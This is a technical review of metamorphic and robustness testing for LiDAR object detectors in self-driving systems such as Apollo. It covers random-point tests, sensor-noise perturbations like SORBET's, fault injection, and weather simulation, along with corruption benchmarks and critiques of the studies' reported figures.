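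The rise from 2.7% to 33.5% is strong evidence that the added points had an effect, because run-to-run variation alone would produce about the same rate in all three series. A control matters most for the 10-point series. If every added point had the same independent chance of removing an obstacle, a rate of 12.1% at 100 points would imply about 1.3% at 10 points, half of what Zhou and Sun found. Some of the excess may be variation that would occur without any added points. A few frames may also have contained obstacles so close to the cut-off that almost any change removed them.

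A second run on the 1,000 unchanged frames would help settle this. The missing pedestrian would also be more convincing if the detector found the pedestrian in every rerun of the original frame and in no rerun of the changed one.

### Whether a sensor could record such points

Zhou and Sun suggest that the extra points could represent particles in the air or sensor noise. Their example of an insect 100 m away is a poor one, because neighbouring measurements of the HDL-64E are about 30 cm apart horizontally and 70 cm vertically at that distance, so an insect would nearly always be between them. With Apollo's default settings, it would also be outside the network's 60 m grid. Dust or spray close to the car is a more realistic example.

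Random placement creates points that no sensor would record. Some lie behind walls, and others are only a few metres from the car but as high as a distant rooftop, which puts them above the highest beam. A real particle that reflects a pulse would also usually prevent the sensor from recording the point behind it, but Zhou and Sun kept all the original points.

The violations are still faults, because the filter should discard points outside the region whatever their origin. Zhou and Sun describe 2.7% as the probability that 10 random points make the car miss an obstacle on the road, but that figure applies only to their way of scattering points. Nobody knows how often a working sensor produces anything similar. Pham and colleagues later tested an Apollo model with centimetre-scale noise, which is closer to what a sensor produces.

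### A software fault or an expected error?

Baidu's Apollo team acknowledged the finding on 19 March 2018, writing "It might happen", and suggested fine-tuning the models with data augmentation. Zhou and Sun agreed that their failing scans could serve as training data. The day before Baidu's reply, a self-driving Uber had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The Uber carried the same type of LiDAR, but Zhou and Sun had no access to its software, and their test is not evidence about the cause of that crash.

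The two sides nevertheless described the problem differently. For Zhou and Sun, software that violates a necessary relation must contain a fault for a developer to find and correct. In its reply, the Apollo team treated the lost obstacles as errors of a statistical model, which more training can make rarer but may never eliminate.

The best argument for a fault is that points outside the region of interest can affect the network's input. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), a study of laser attacks on Apollo, describes a network that receives only the points inside this region, as does the main text of Apollo's documentation. But the same documentation lists the setting "use_full_cloud", on by default, which computes the network's eight numbers per cell from all points in the original scan. With this setting on, a stray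 point beside the road can turn an empty cell into an occupied one and determine its height. Because the network combines neighbouring cells, this can change its estimate for a pedestrian nearby. A thousand points are less than 1% of a frame, but a single point can change a cell's greatest height.

Zhou and Sun do not report which setting they used. With the setting off, the network should receive identical input in both tests, except for points near the region's edge that the 25 cm grid puts on the wrong side. A tester could rerun the failing pairs with the setting off. If the losses stopped, the developers could fix the problem in a configuration file without retraining.

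The argument for an expected error is that a network may detect objects better when its input includes their surroundings. *On the Robustness of 3D Object Detectors* (2022) supports this with a test on indoor scenes. It left the objects intact but replaced the background with noise, and none of the detectors could then find chairs with certainty. Replacing a whole background is far more drastic than adding 10 points, but the result shows that detectors learn to use context, and a detector that uses context will sometimes react to irrelevant parts of it. On the other hand, the filter seems to help Apollo's network. Autoware, another open-source driving system, reuses the network without the filter, and according to the documentation of its *lidar apollo segmentation tvm nodes*, this may reduce performance.

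"Fault" is a fair word for the pipeline as a whole because, according to Apollo's documentation, background points are removed before the network runs. Either the software or the documentation is wrong. One lost obstacle is little evidence of a fault in the network alone, since no detector finds everything. A numerical requirement would be more useful. For example, the developers could require that adding 10 points outside the region raise the share of frames that lose an obstacle by no more than 1 in 10,000 over the share found by rerunning unchanged frames.

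The test doesn't support calling the errors fatal, as Zhou and Sun and *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving* (2024) do. No car was driving, even in simulation, and the tracker might have kept track of a pedestrian the detector missed for one frame. Longer gaps in detection can be dangerous. In a simulation described in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Apollo lost a pedestrian for a few frames, planned a new path that ignored them, and detected them again too late to prevent a collision. Zhou and Sun changed frames one at a time, so their results don't show whether stray points could cause a gap that long. To find out, a tester could add points to several consecutive frames with the tracker switched on.

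It is also unclear how closely the tested network resembled the one in Baidu's own cars. Zhou and Sun describe Apollo as the software in those cars, but Apollo's documentation calls the supplied model a sample for experiments only.

### Later versions of Apollo

The 2018 rates don't apply to current versions of Apollo. By version 6.0, Apollo's *Lidar Perception* listed PointPillars as the main detection method, and Apollo's developers later reorganised the module so that users can swap detection models. Like the older network, PointPillars combines neighbouring columns of points, so it could have a similar weakness.

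Zhang, Towey and colleagues later applied metamorphic testing to Apollo's camera module only, in *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module* (2023). They changed the brightness in parts of driving scenes and found inconsistencies in the obstacles that Apollo detected. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the random-point test on one of Apollo's newer LiDAR detectors.

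## Perturbing points within the sensor's own error

Zhou and Sun scattered their extra points at random, without basing them on a sensor's specification. Sensor manufacturers publish how far off an ordinary measurement may be. The strictest form of invariance test moves each point by no more than that amount. The sensor could have recorded nearly the same scan itself, so the detector should return the same boxes.

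Pham and colleagues built SORBET, a test tool based on this idea, and described it in 2024. *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2025) revises that account and reports a larger retraining experiment.

### What a data sheet promises

Published accuracy figures differ for the Velodyne HDL-64E, the sensor used to record KITTI. KITTI's description gives 2 cm, Velodyne lists ±2 cm as typical for the S3 model, and Apollo's *Installation guide of Velodyne HDL64E-S3* gives less than 2 cm. Pham and colleagues also found a figure of 5 cm in a manual. They chose 2 cm, reasoning that if an error that small disturbs a detector, a larger one would disturb it more.

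Ouster, another LiDAR manufacturer, calculates accuracy from the mean of 100 measurements of a static target. Averaging removes most of the random scatter, so the figure measures a steady offset. Ouster reports the scatter of single measurements separately as precision, stated as one standard deviation.

The data sheet for Ouster's *OS2 Long-Range High-Resolution Imaging Lidar* (2020) shows how much accuracy and precision can differ. Accuracy is ±3 cm on matt surfaces and ±10 cm on retroreflectors, which send light straight back to its source. Precision on a dark surface is 2.5 cm up to 30 m, 4 cm up to 60 m and 8 cm beyond. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one reading in three at 70 m is off by more than 8 cm. Precision for Ouster's OS1 is 1 cm between 1 and 20 m and 5 cm beyond 50 m, so a noise budget for one sensor doesn't apply to another.

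An error in measured range moves a point along the laser beam, but SORBET moves points in any direction. The OS2's beam angles are accurate to 0.01 degrees, which is less than 0.2 cm sideways at 10 m. If the HDL-64E is similar, a sideways shift of 2 cm at that distance is more than ten times too large. A test that stays strictly within the specification would put most of the shift along the beam.

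A recorded scan already contains the sensor's error. Adding independent noise of the same size raises the standard deviation by a factor of √2, or about 41%, so the follow-up scan is noisier than a real one. A tester could avoid this by parking the car and recording ten seconds of a street with a few parked cars and nothing moving. That gives about 100 scans that differ only by sensor noise, and the detector's boxes should agree in all of them.

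### Four changes and what they rest on

In the basic test, SORBET replaces a point p by p′:

p′ = p + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ 2 cm

The limit applies to the combined shift in x, y and z. For comparison, one corruption benchmark shifts points by 5 cm along an axis at its mildest setting. Pham and colleagues shift either the whole cloud or only the points inside KITTI's labelled boxes. In a third variant, they shift the points inside the boxes all in one direction, as a badly calibrated sensor might.

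They repeat each version with uniform, Gaussian and Laplacian noise. The 2024 text says these distributions are used to select which points move, while the 2025 text says the shifts are drawn from them. This difference affects how many points move and by how much.

| Change | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Range error | up to 2 cm | accuracy figures for the sensor; the directions and distributions are assumptions |
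| Missing points | 1 in 10,000, from the whole cloud or from objects | a rate in the Ouster manual, but for extra points |
| Darker or lighter objects | 60% fewer or 67% more points on each object | an assumption, using numbers from a study of car colours |
| Error that grows with distance | 2.5 cm up to 30 m, 4 cm up to 60 m, 8 cm beyond | the OS2's precision, applied to scans from a Velodyne |

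The second row is based on a misreading of the manual. Ouster gives a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, and a false positive is a point where there is no surface. To imitate that rate, a tester would have to add about 10 to 12 points to a frame of 100,000 to 120,000. SORBET instead removes that many points, which imitates lost pulses. Lost pulses are a plausible fault, but the manual gives no such rate for them.

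The colour change has the weakest basis. In 2024 Pham and colleagues wrote that they could not find actual percentages for each colour and material, and called their numbers assumptions. In the 2025 version they describe the same numbers as informed by empirical data. They remove 60% of the points to simulate a change from white to black, and add 67% to simulate a change from blue to white. The tool removes the same share at every distance. According to its data sheet, an OS2 detects a surface that reflects 10% of the light with more than 90% probability at 80 m and more than 50% at 100 m. A loss of 60% would therefore be normal only beyond 100 m. Glossy black paint may do worse, since it can deflect a pulse away from the sensor, but a black car 10 m away should not lose most of its points merely because it is dark. This change belongs with the harsher tests, outside the sensor's ordinary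 error.

The numbers for error that grows with distance come from a manual. If SORBET draws shifts uniformly between −8 and +8 cm, their standard deviation is 4.6 cm, which is less than the 8 cm in the data sheet. That is still too large for KITTI's sensor if its scatter stays near 2 cm.

### Five detectors on KITTI

Pham and colleagues tested PointPillars, PointRCNN, Voxel R-CNN, TED (the transformation-equivariant detector by Wu, Wen and colleagues) and the neural network from Apollo 5.5. The versions of Voxel R-CNN and TED they used detect only cars. They applied 15 variants of the changes to 3,769 labelled KITTI seed frames, which contain nearly 20,000 objects, to produce 56,535 altered frames. They ran each detector five times on every input to allow for instability.

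They report two main measures. The first is how much the number of detected objects differs after the change, where an object counts as detected if its box reaches KITTI's IoU limit for its class. The second is the number of boxes that moved by more than 10 cm in x, y or z. For this measure, a box needs an IoU of only 0.25 with its label.

Both measures use KITTI's labels, as does the step that finds the points on each object. SORBET therefore needs labels, although a tester could do without them by shifting the whole cloud and matching the two sets of boxes directly.

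The table gives the first measure as a percentage of the objects each detector found in the unchanged scans. Rows with shifts of up to 2 cm use the Gaussian results.

| Change | PointPillars | PointRCNN | Voxel R-CNN | TED | Apollo 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects found in unchanged scans | 13,296 | 13,047 | 11,908 | 13,064 | 9,777 |
| Shift, whole cloud | 6.1% | 13.9% | 6.4% | 3.0% | 6.4% |
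| Shift, objects only | 2.9% | 10.8% | 4.5% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Shift, one direction | 2.1% | 9.7% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| Point removed from objects | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 60% fewer points on objects | 20.8% | 23.5% | 15.0% | 9.8% | 20.1% |
| 67% more points on objects | 4.0% | 13.2% | 5.2% | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| Error that grows with distance | 6.3% | 13.7% | 8.6% | 3.9% | 6.6% |

The 2024 paper's two headline figures both come from PointRCNN. Uniform noise of up to 2 cm over the whole cloud changed its count by 17.5%, and removing 60% of the points on objects changed it by 23.5%. Among the other four detectors, the largest change from 2 cm noise was 9.6%, for PointPillars.

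The two versions contain the same counts but describe them differently. The 2024 summary says that up to 17.5% of objects were either lost or badly shifted. The 2025 summary reports a change of up to 17.5% in the number of objects detected and, separately, large shifts in up to 20.4% of detected objects. The tables match the 2025 wording better, though the largest share of shifted boxes under 2 cm noise is 21.1%, not 20.4%. The 2025 table also omits the column for removed points, but the text still discusses those results.

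Shifting only the points on objects harmed detection less than shifting the whole cloud. Pham and colleagues suggest that detectors also use points outside an object's bounding box, which fits earlier tests where detection depended on the surroundings. TED was the most stable detector, perhaps partly because it only has to find cars, which are large.

Oddly, uniform noise on objects caused no changed counts or large shifts for PointPillars, Voxel R-CNN or TED. The paper's explanation is that their boxes were already imprecise and that points outside the box matter too. But both reasons apply equally to Gaussian noise, which changed PointPillars' count by 391 with the same 2 cm limit. An error in the code, or uniform noise that moved far fewer points, would better explain the zeros.

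Some boxes did shift much further than the points, but these large shifts were rare, and the typical box did not amplify the noise fivefold. The 2025 version reports that a 2 cm shift in the points typically became a shift of five to eight times that size in the boxes. However, the 2024 version explains that the medians behind this claim cover only boxes that moved by more than 10 cm, which is already five times 2 cm. With uniform noise over the whole cloud, only 2.3% of PointPillars' boxes moved that far, so the median over all its boxes must be below 10 cm.

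### Flicker and lost objects

A change in the number of detected objects can mean that the detector lost a pedestrian it had detected with high confidence, or that a borderline box crossed the confidence threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and small noise changes a box's score with a standard deviation of 0.03. A box with a score of 0.52 falls below the threshold in about one scan in four. A box with a score of 0.9 is more than 13 standard deviations above the threshold, so if it disappears, the cause is something other than ordinary variation in the score.

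Apollo's reaction to removed points looks like this kind of flicker. Pham and colleagues trace the lost objects to a filter that checks the combined confidence of all points in a region against a threshold, and losing one point can push that confidence too low. Apollo also requires at least three points per cluster, so an object with exactly three disappears when it loses one.

SORBET's measure adds a second threshold, the IoU with the label. In unchanged scans, the detectors' boxes had an average IoU of 0.7 to 0.8, at or just above the 0.7 limit for cars. A car box 2 m wide falls to that limit when it is about 35 cm to the side of the label. If a box is already 34 cm off, another 2 cm makes the car count as lost, though that shift would hardly affect the planned braking. The published percentages don't show how many of the changes were small shifts across the threshold.

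Unlike Zhou and Sun, Pham and colleagues report reruns on unchanged scans. PointPillars gave identical results in all five runs, while PointRCNN's count varied by four to seven objects. This variation is tiny compared with the 2,285 objects behind the 17.5%, but it is a large fraction of the 17-object change in PointRCNN's count after a point was removed.

For Apollo, the second measure suggests a much larger background variation. Removing a point or two moved 1,510 of its boxes by more than 10 cm. Adding Gaussian noise to every object moved 1,590, and adding it to the whole cloud moved 1,924. Removing a point or two is unlikely to have nearly the same effect as moving every point, so most of these boxes may shift between any two runs. Pham and colleagues do not report how many of Apollo's boxes move when the scan stays the same.

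It also helps to count losses and gains separately. Noise pushes some borderline boxes below the threshold and others above it, so pure flicker produces roughly equal numbers of both. With b objects lost and c gained, the imbalance is:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If a detector loses 300 objects and gains 280, z is 0.8, which chance easily explains. If it loses 300 and gains 60, z is 12.6, and the change has made objects harder to detect. The formula treats objects as independent, so including neighbouring frames from one drive would exaggerate z. SORBET reports a single number that either counts losses and gains together or offsets one against the other, and the papers don't say clearly which. The number must reflect more than losses, because adding points to objects slightly improved detection and still produced differences of 1.8% to 13.2%.

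To check whether noise makes the detector lose a clear object, a tester can draw new noise for the same frame 100 times and record the score of every box each time. By the wider margins described earlier, a box that starts at 0.9 and falls below 0.4 in even one draw deserves a closer look. A box whose score stays between 0.48 and 0.53 shows only that the detector's confidence was borderline from the start.

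### From shifted boxes to predicted paths

Flicker can still affect the car, because other software uses successive boxes to predict where each road user will go. Pham and colleagues took the position errors their noise had caused in Apollo's detector for objects within 10 m and added them to the input of two path predictors. They tested Trajectron++, a research model, on 150 nuScenes scenes, and Apollo's own predictor in a simulator with one other car in a parallel lane. They applied the errors to every frame or every third frame. In a separate test with Trajectron++, they replaced one position with the one from the previous frame.

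In the average case, errors in every frame or every third frame changed Trajectron++'s predicted path by less than 16 cm. A car of ordinary width has nearly a metre on each side in a 3.6 m lane, so this change is too small to produce a false prediction of a lane change. The worst 1% of cases were more serious. The largest position error, 5.9 m sideways, moved the end of the predicted path by 8.6 m and onto the pavement when applied to every third frame. The 5.9 m error is puzzling, because the 2025 paper gives 2.3 m as the largest shift of any detected box.

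Repeating one old position moved the predicted path sideways by 1.8 m on average, and moved its end by 9.77 m in the worst 1% of cases. The 9.77 m shift has little to do with the 2 cm of sensor-sized noise that the 2025 paper presents as its cause. The labelled frames of nuScenes are half a second apart, so if the predictor used only those, the repeated position of a car driving at 10 m/s was 5 m behind the true one. The experiment shows what can happen when a detector misses a car in one frame, for whatever reason, and the tracker fills the gap badly.

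The results for Apollo's predictor are harder to believe. A constant offset in every frame leaves a car's speed and direction unchanged, so the predicted path should shift by the same amount, as it did with Trajectron++. In Apollo, an offset of 6 cm sideways and 2 cm along the road moved the end of the path by 21.8 m along the road, while an offset of several metres moved it by 0.4 m. Variation between simulator runs explains this pattern better than sensitivity to small errors. Pham and colleagues mention such fluctuations, so they ran every case 20 times and averaged only the runs that fitted a common profile.

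The 2025 version omits the movements along the road. It reports that errors in every frame grew by up to 17.3 times on average over the path and 25.6 times at its end, but those ratios appear in its table under errors in every third frame. In some of the worst cases, Apollo stopped briefly when it didn't need to, but its planned route did not change.

### Retraining on noisy scans

Pham and colleagues also retrained PointPillars, PointRCNN and Voxel R-CNN on sets in which two thirds of the frames contained added noise or missing points, keeping the total number of frames the same. After training with 2 cm noise over the whole cloud, the difference in detected objects fell by 6.7%, 0.8% and 10.6% respectively.

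These must be relative reductions, because noise had changed Voxel R-CNN's count by only 6.4%. A reduction of 10.6% therefore removes about 80 of its 762 differences. The number of correctly detected objects in noisy scans rose by 0.3% to 1.2%. Both versions of the study report these six figures, but the 2024 text attributes them to uniform noise and the 2025 text to Gaussian noise.

Training on objects with 60% fewer points had larger effects, both good and bad. The retrained detectors found 6.5% to 10.8% more objects in thinned scans, but 4.4% to 5.1% fewer in ordinary ones. Pham and colleagues attribute the loss to the fixed size of the training set, in which thinned objects displaced normal ones. The obvious next experiment is to train on a larger set that keeps all the original frames. As long as the loss remains, retraining is a poor choice for a car whose scans are mostly ordinary.

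### When the sensor is faulty

A cracked lens or a loose mounting takes a sensor outside its specification, and testers can no longer expect the detector to return the same boxes. If a bump turns the LiDAR by one degree, every point 50 m away moves sideways by 87 cm, and a good detector moves its boxes with the points. The detector is working correctly, but the car now has the wrong position for every object, so a useful test must check what the whole car does.

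In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) went part by part through the sensors of Apollo, a driving system that combines camera and LiDAR data, and listed how each part could fail. They use "active" for faults that come from damage, such as a stone hitting the camera lens or a rough road shifting the LiDAR. Passive faults come from the surroundings, such as raindrops on the lens or an oncoming car's high beam flooding the LiDAR's receiver. They list 16 types of camera fault, seven active and nine passive.

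Their fuzzer, FADE, runs a simulated drive with and without a fault and looks for safety violations that the fault caused. This is the same source and follow-up comparison, applied to the car's behaviour. The comparison matters because Apollo may also crash with healthy sensors, which earlier tests that injected camera faults did not rule out. FADE searches for dangerous strengths of each fault with a genetic algorithm, which varies and recombines the most promising settings.

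Tian and colleagues then reproduced more than 60% of the violations on a real vehicle running Apollo 6.0. The others may not have recurred because the simulator exaggerated the fault, or because the physical test did not match the simulated conditions closely enough. SORBET has no comparable check on a real car.

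## Simulating weather and moving the whole scene

A tester can also change every point in a scan by moving the whole scene or simulating bad weather. Both ideas come from tests of camera-based steering. *DeepTest* requires the steering angle to stay roughly the same under new weather or lighting, blur, and small affine changes, which shift, rotate, stretch or shear the whole image.

*LiRTest* (2022) applied the same approach to LiDAR. Its developers call it the first automated tool for testing LiDAR-based autonomous vehicles. It implements a metamorphic relation specific to driving systems and uses affine and weather operators to make follow-up scans. In experiments on several 3D object detectors, the changed scans activated different neurons and revealed erroneous behaviour under various driving conditions. Retraining on the generated scans improved detection precision. Activating different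 neurons is a modest result, because a scan that no sensor could record may also activate them. The errors are informative only if the operators are realistic and the relation holds for them.

### Moving, scaling and mirroring a scene

Rotation turns every box with the scene, as in the earlier example. The other operators also have exact rules for a box with centre (x, y, z) and heading h:

| Operator | Expected box | Could a sensor record the result? |
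|---|---|---|
| Shift d metres forward | centre (x + d, y, z), same size and heading | no, except approximately for small d |
| Scale by s about the sensor | centre (sx, sy, sz), each side s times as long, same heading | yes, in a world s times as large |
| Mirror left to right | centre (x, −y, z), same size, heading −h | yes, apart from the direction of spin |
| Mirror front to back | centre (−x, y, z), same size, heading 180° − h | yes, apart from the direction of spin |

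Every object in a shifted scene keeps the number of points it had at its old distance, just as a single car does when it is moved without a new simulation. The empty areas behind objects, their shadows, also point the wrong way. For example, a van at (10, 3) casts a shadow at 17 degrees to the left. Shifting the scene 5 m forward puts the van at (15, 3), where its shadow should be at 11 degrees but stays at 17.

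Shifts of a few centimetres avoid most of this and are useful for testing detectors that divide space into a grid. Apollo's older network uses cells 23 cm wide, so shifting the scene by one whole cell leaves the points grouped as before, while shifting it by half a cell regroups them. If the detector misses a car only after the half-cell shift, the grid is the likely cause.

Vertical shifts instead test whether a detector depends on the sensor's height. KITTI's sensor was always 1.73 m above the road, so a detector trained on KITTI may have learned to expect the road that far below the sensor. Raising the scene by 30 cm imitates a lower mounting, though the rings of points on the road keep the spacing they had at the original height. The result would be useful to a manufacturer that wants to use one detector in both a car and a van.

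Scaling keeps every point on its own laser beam, so a sensor could record the resulting pattern. The problem is that scaling also resizes the objects. At s = 1.05, a 4 m car becomes 4.2 m long, which is ordinary. At s = 1.5, it is 6 m long and 2.25 m high, and a detector that relabels it as a van is arguably right. The relation therefore needs a narrow range of s.

Mirroring left to right is the safest of these operators. It puts traffic on a German street on the left and makes the laser head appear to spin the other way, but the reversed spin only matters for fast-moving objects. A detector that fails this test may have learned to expect oncoming cars on one side of the road.

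*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* includes shear among its 31 LiDAR perturbations. Shear has no exact metamorphic relation for bounding boxes, because a sheared box no longer has right angles and a detector can't output that shape.

### How fog changes a scan

Fog weakens the echo from a solid surface and adds echoes from water droplets. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021), derive both effects from the path of a single laser pulse. In clear air, the received power falls with the square of the distance R. In fog, the pulse also loses a fixed share of its power with every metre. It keeps exp(−aR) of its power on the way out and the same share again on the way back, so:

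P_fog(R) = exp(−aR) · exp(−aR) · P_clear(R) = exp(−2aR) · P_clear(R)

The attenuation coefficient a depends on the fog's density. Visibility, the distance at which a beam of light has 5% of its power left, is about 3/a. A recorded intensity already includes the inverse-square loss with distance, so a simulator only has to multiply the intensity of a point at distance R by exp(−2aR).

| Visibility | a, per metre | Strength left from 10 m | From 20 m | From 50 m |
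|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 0.005 | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 150 m | 0.02 | 67% | 45% | 14% |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 30% | 9% | 0.25% |

Droplets reflect light all along the beam. The nearest ones reflect the most back, except very close to the sensor, where the receiver's field of view doesn't yet cover the beam. The droplet echo therefore peaks a few metres from the car. When this echo is stronger than the weakened echo from the solid surface, the sensor detects the droplets instead of the surface.

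The simulation by Hahner and colleagues treats each recorded point as follows:

1. It multiplies the point's intensity by exp(−2aR).
2. It computes the strongest echo from droplets between the sensor and the point.
3. If the droplet echo is weaker, the point stays where it is, with its new intensity.
4. If the droplet echo is stronger, the point moves along its beam to the distance of that echo, multiplied by a random factor between ½ and 2.

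This reproduces a pattern in recorded fog. Stray points appear where the beam travels a long way without hitting anything solid, such as over an open field, but hardly any appear in front of a nearby hill.

As an artefact of the algorithm, whether a point survives depends only on its distance. The algorithm estimates the pulse's power from the point's own intensity and assumes the same reflectivity for all surfaces, so the intensity cancels out of the comparison in steps 3 and 4. With the published settings for 50 m visibility, and a receiver that covers the whole beam from about 1 m, the algorithm loses points beyond roughly 35 m. A black car and a white car therefore disappear at the same distance, whereas in real fog the black one should disappear first.

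The algorithm also never deletes a point, however faint, and it can't add droplet echoes in directions where the original scan has no point, such as the open sky.

### Rain, snow and wet roads

Snow needs a different model because a single flake is large enough to block part of a beam. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a method that places flakes at random around the sensor, in numbers that depend on the snowfall rate, then computes how much of each beam every flake blocks and adjusts the measured return. Raindrops likewise weaken distant echoes and add stray ones.

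Rain also leaves water on the road, which reflects part of the pulse away from the sensor like a mirror. To simulate this, Kong and colleagues reduce the intensity of the ground points and delete those that fall below the sensor's noise level. It is fair to require strict invariance here because the change leaves every point on road users in place.

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* uses three fog models, two from existing toolkits and a less compute-intensive one in which the signal decays exponentially with distance. Using several models is a good precaution because if the detector misses a car under all three, one simulator's artefacts are less likely to be the cause.

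### What to require in fog

DeepTest's rule that bad weather should barely change the output is reasonable for steering, because fog does not change how the road bends. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) similarly changes the weather in a camera image to snow, keeps the lane's direction, and requires the error to stay below a threshold.

A threshold on position isn't enough for a detector, because fog can remove an object's points altogether. At 50 m visibility, a car 50 m away returns 0.25% of its usual signal. Strict invariance would count a missing box for that car as a violation, even though the detector would have too little data to justify reporting it.

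The physics gives a distance limit. Suppose the sensor can only just detect a surface at distance R_c in clear air. In fog it can only just detect the same surface at the distance r where the two received signals are equal:

exp(−2ar) / r² = 1 / R_c², which simplifies to r · exp(ar) = R_c

For R_c = 120 m, the limit is about 80 m at a visibility of 600 m, 47 m at 150 m and 26 m at 50 m. For a darker surface with R_c = 50 m, it is 17 m at a visibility of 50 m. The car should slow down when its sensor's range shrinks this much, but the shorter range is not a fault in the detector.

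A tester who simulates the fog can do better still, by counting the points that the simulator left in place on each object. A workable relation is:

every box b in D(x) with r(b) ≤ r_max and n(b) ≥ n_min has a partner in D(T(x))

Here r(b) is the distance to the box and n(b) is the number of points in the box that stayed in place. The distance limit accounts for simulators that keep faint points a real sensor would lose, and the minimum number of points accounts for objects that the fog has left with few points.

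The partner box may deviate by the usual tolerance. DeepTest's warning about tolerances also applies to these limits, because loose limits hide real failures. If r_max is 10 m, the test checks very little of the street.

New boxes should be counted separately, because droplet echoes form a cloud of points a few metres from the car, and a detector that mistakes the cloud for an obstacle could make the car brake unnecessarily. Testing several fog densities also helps, just as removing points from a car in steps does.

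### Corruption benchmarks

Corruption benchmarks apply similar changes but measure accuracy against human labels. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) covers 13 changes to the whole scene (including rain, snow, fog and missing beams) and 12 to single objects.

Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, designed 27 corruptions and tested 24 models. Those totals cover three datasets. Their KITTI version, KITTI-C, has 24 corruptions, each at five strengths, and results for 11 models, six of which use only LiDAR. They measure the relative loss of average precision:

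RCE = (AP_clean − AP_corrupted) / AP_clean

Simulated rain and snow reduced every model's AP for cars on KITTI-C by more than 35%. PointPillars fell from 78.4 to 36.2 in rain. On nuScenes, however, a PointPillars model scored 27.7 both with and without simulated rain.

Dong and colleagues suggest that nuScenes detectors cope because their training data includes rain. KITTI's stricter rule for matching boxes may explain part of the difference. The snow benchmarks for the two datasets also use different simulators.

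Labels don't solve the problem of invisible objects. Dong and colleagues chose corruption strengths at which people could still detect the objects, but made exceptions for two changes that can delete objects completely. The benchmark keeps the labels of deleted objects, so even a perfect detector would lose AP. Labels can also be in the wrong place. If an error in the car's estimated motion rotates a scan but not its labels, a detector whose boxes follow the points scores badly. A metamorphic test would rotate the expected boxes too.

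*Robo3D* applies eight corruptions at three strengths to 34 models, including detectors and networks that label individual points. Its version of KITTI shares the name KITTI-C with another dataset, so figures reported for KITTI-C can come from either one. Kong and colleagues report that models with higher scores on clean data aren't more resilient, whereas Dong and colleagues find that robustness rises with clean accuracy. These results are compatible because Dong and colleagues compare the AP that remains after corruption, while Kong and colleagues compare the share of the clean score that remains. A detector with a higher clean AP can lose a larger share of it and still have a higher AP after corruption.

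Kong and colleagues also found that detectors trained on 64-beam scans performed worse under snow and motion blur than those trained on the sparser nuScenes scans. A violation rate measured on KITTI may therefore not apply to a car with a different sensor.

### Simulated and recorded weather

Hahner and colleagues trained five detectors on clear scans and tested them on recorded fog from the Seeing Through Fog dataset, which uses the same sensor model as KITTI. The table compares their results with those from KITTI-C. Each value in the simulated columns is an average over five strengths. All values are AP for cars of moderate difficulty, at an IoU threshold of 0.7 for KITTI-C and 0.5 for the recorded scans.

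| Detector | KITTI, unaltered | Simulated rain | Simulated snow | Simulated fog | Recorded clear weather | Recorded dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 84.4 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 79.5 | 77.1 | 46.0 |
| SECOND | 81.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 43.0 |
| PointRCNN | 80.6 | 51.3 | 50.4 | 72.1 | 76.5 | 45.0 |
| Part-A² | 82.5 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 71.6 | 73.8 | 38.2 |
| PointPillars | 78.4 | 36.2 | 36.5 | 64.3 | 74.6 | 35.2 |

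The detectors rank almost identically in simulated and recorded fog, with only SECOND and PointRCNN swapped. Part-A² ranks second on unaltered KITTI scans but fourth in both kinds of fog. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for the simulation because there are only five detectors and their scores in recorded clear weather predict their order in recorded fog just as well.

KITTI-C's results for pedestrians are much less encouraging. PointPillars has an AP of 51.4 for pedestrians in unaltered scans and 0.05 in simulated fog. Since 0.05 is an average over five fog levels, the AP can't exceed 0.25 at any of them, including the mildest, where visibility is 600 m and an echo from 20 m keeps 82% of its strength. Fog that thin can't hide every pedestrian. In recorded dense fog, PointPillars reached 25.4, although at a more lenient IoU threshold of 0.25. The most likely explanation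 is an error in the simulated data, perhaps intensities on a scale absent from the detector's training data. A tester who counted these missed pedestrians as violations would probably be reporting a fault in the simulator.

Dong and colleagues also compared simulated with recorded rain on nuScenes and found that LiDAR detectors' results were largely consistent. PointPillars scored 27.7 in simulated rain, 27.1 in recorded rain and 27.6 in recorded sunshine. Rain hardly affected it, so the comparison can't show whether the simulation reproduces the damage heavier rain would do.

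Training a detector on simulated fog also tests the simulation, because the training should help in real fog only if the two are alike. When Hahner and colleagues added simulated fog to the training scans, AP for cars in recorded dense fog rose by 1.0 to 4.6 points, or 3% to 13% of the gap between clear weather and dense fog, with little change in clear weather. The simulation evidently reproduces some effects of real fog. The gain could be small even if the simulation were accurate, because no training can recover a car whose points the fog has removed.

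*ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) combines physical models with learned corrections and provides pairs of scans, each with an original and a version altered for different weather or a different sensor. These pairs are convenient as source and follow-up tests. The altered scans are generated, so checking their realism still requires recordings of real weather.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of airborne water on a scan more directly in *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*. They placed a 32-beam LiDAR 10 m from a car in an open factory building and sprayed water mist between the two, using four water pressures and four distances between mist and car. They also recorded smoke. The scans had 757 points on the front of the car without mist and between 274 and 325 with it, a loss of 57% to 64%.

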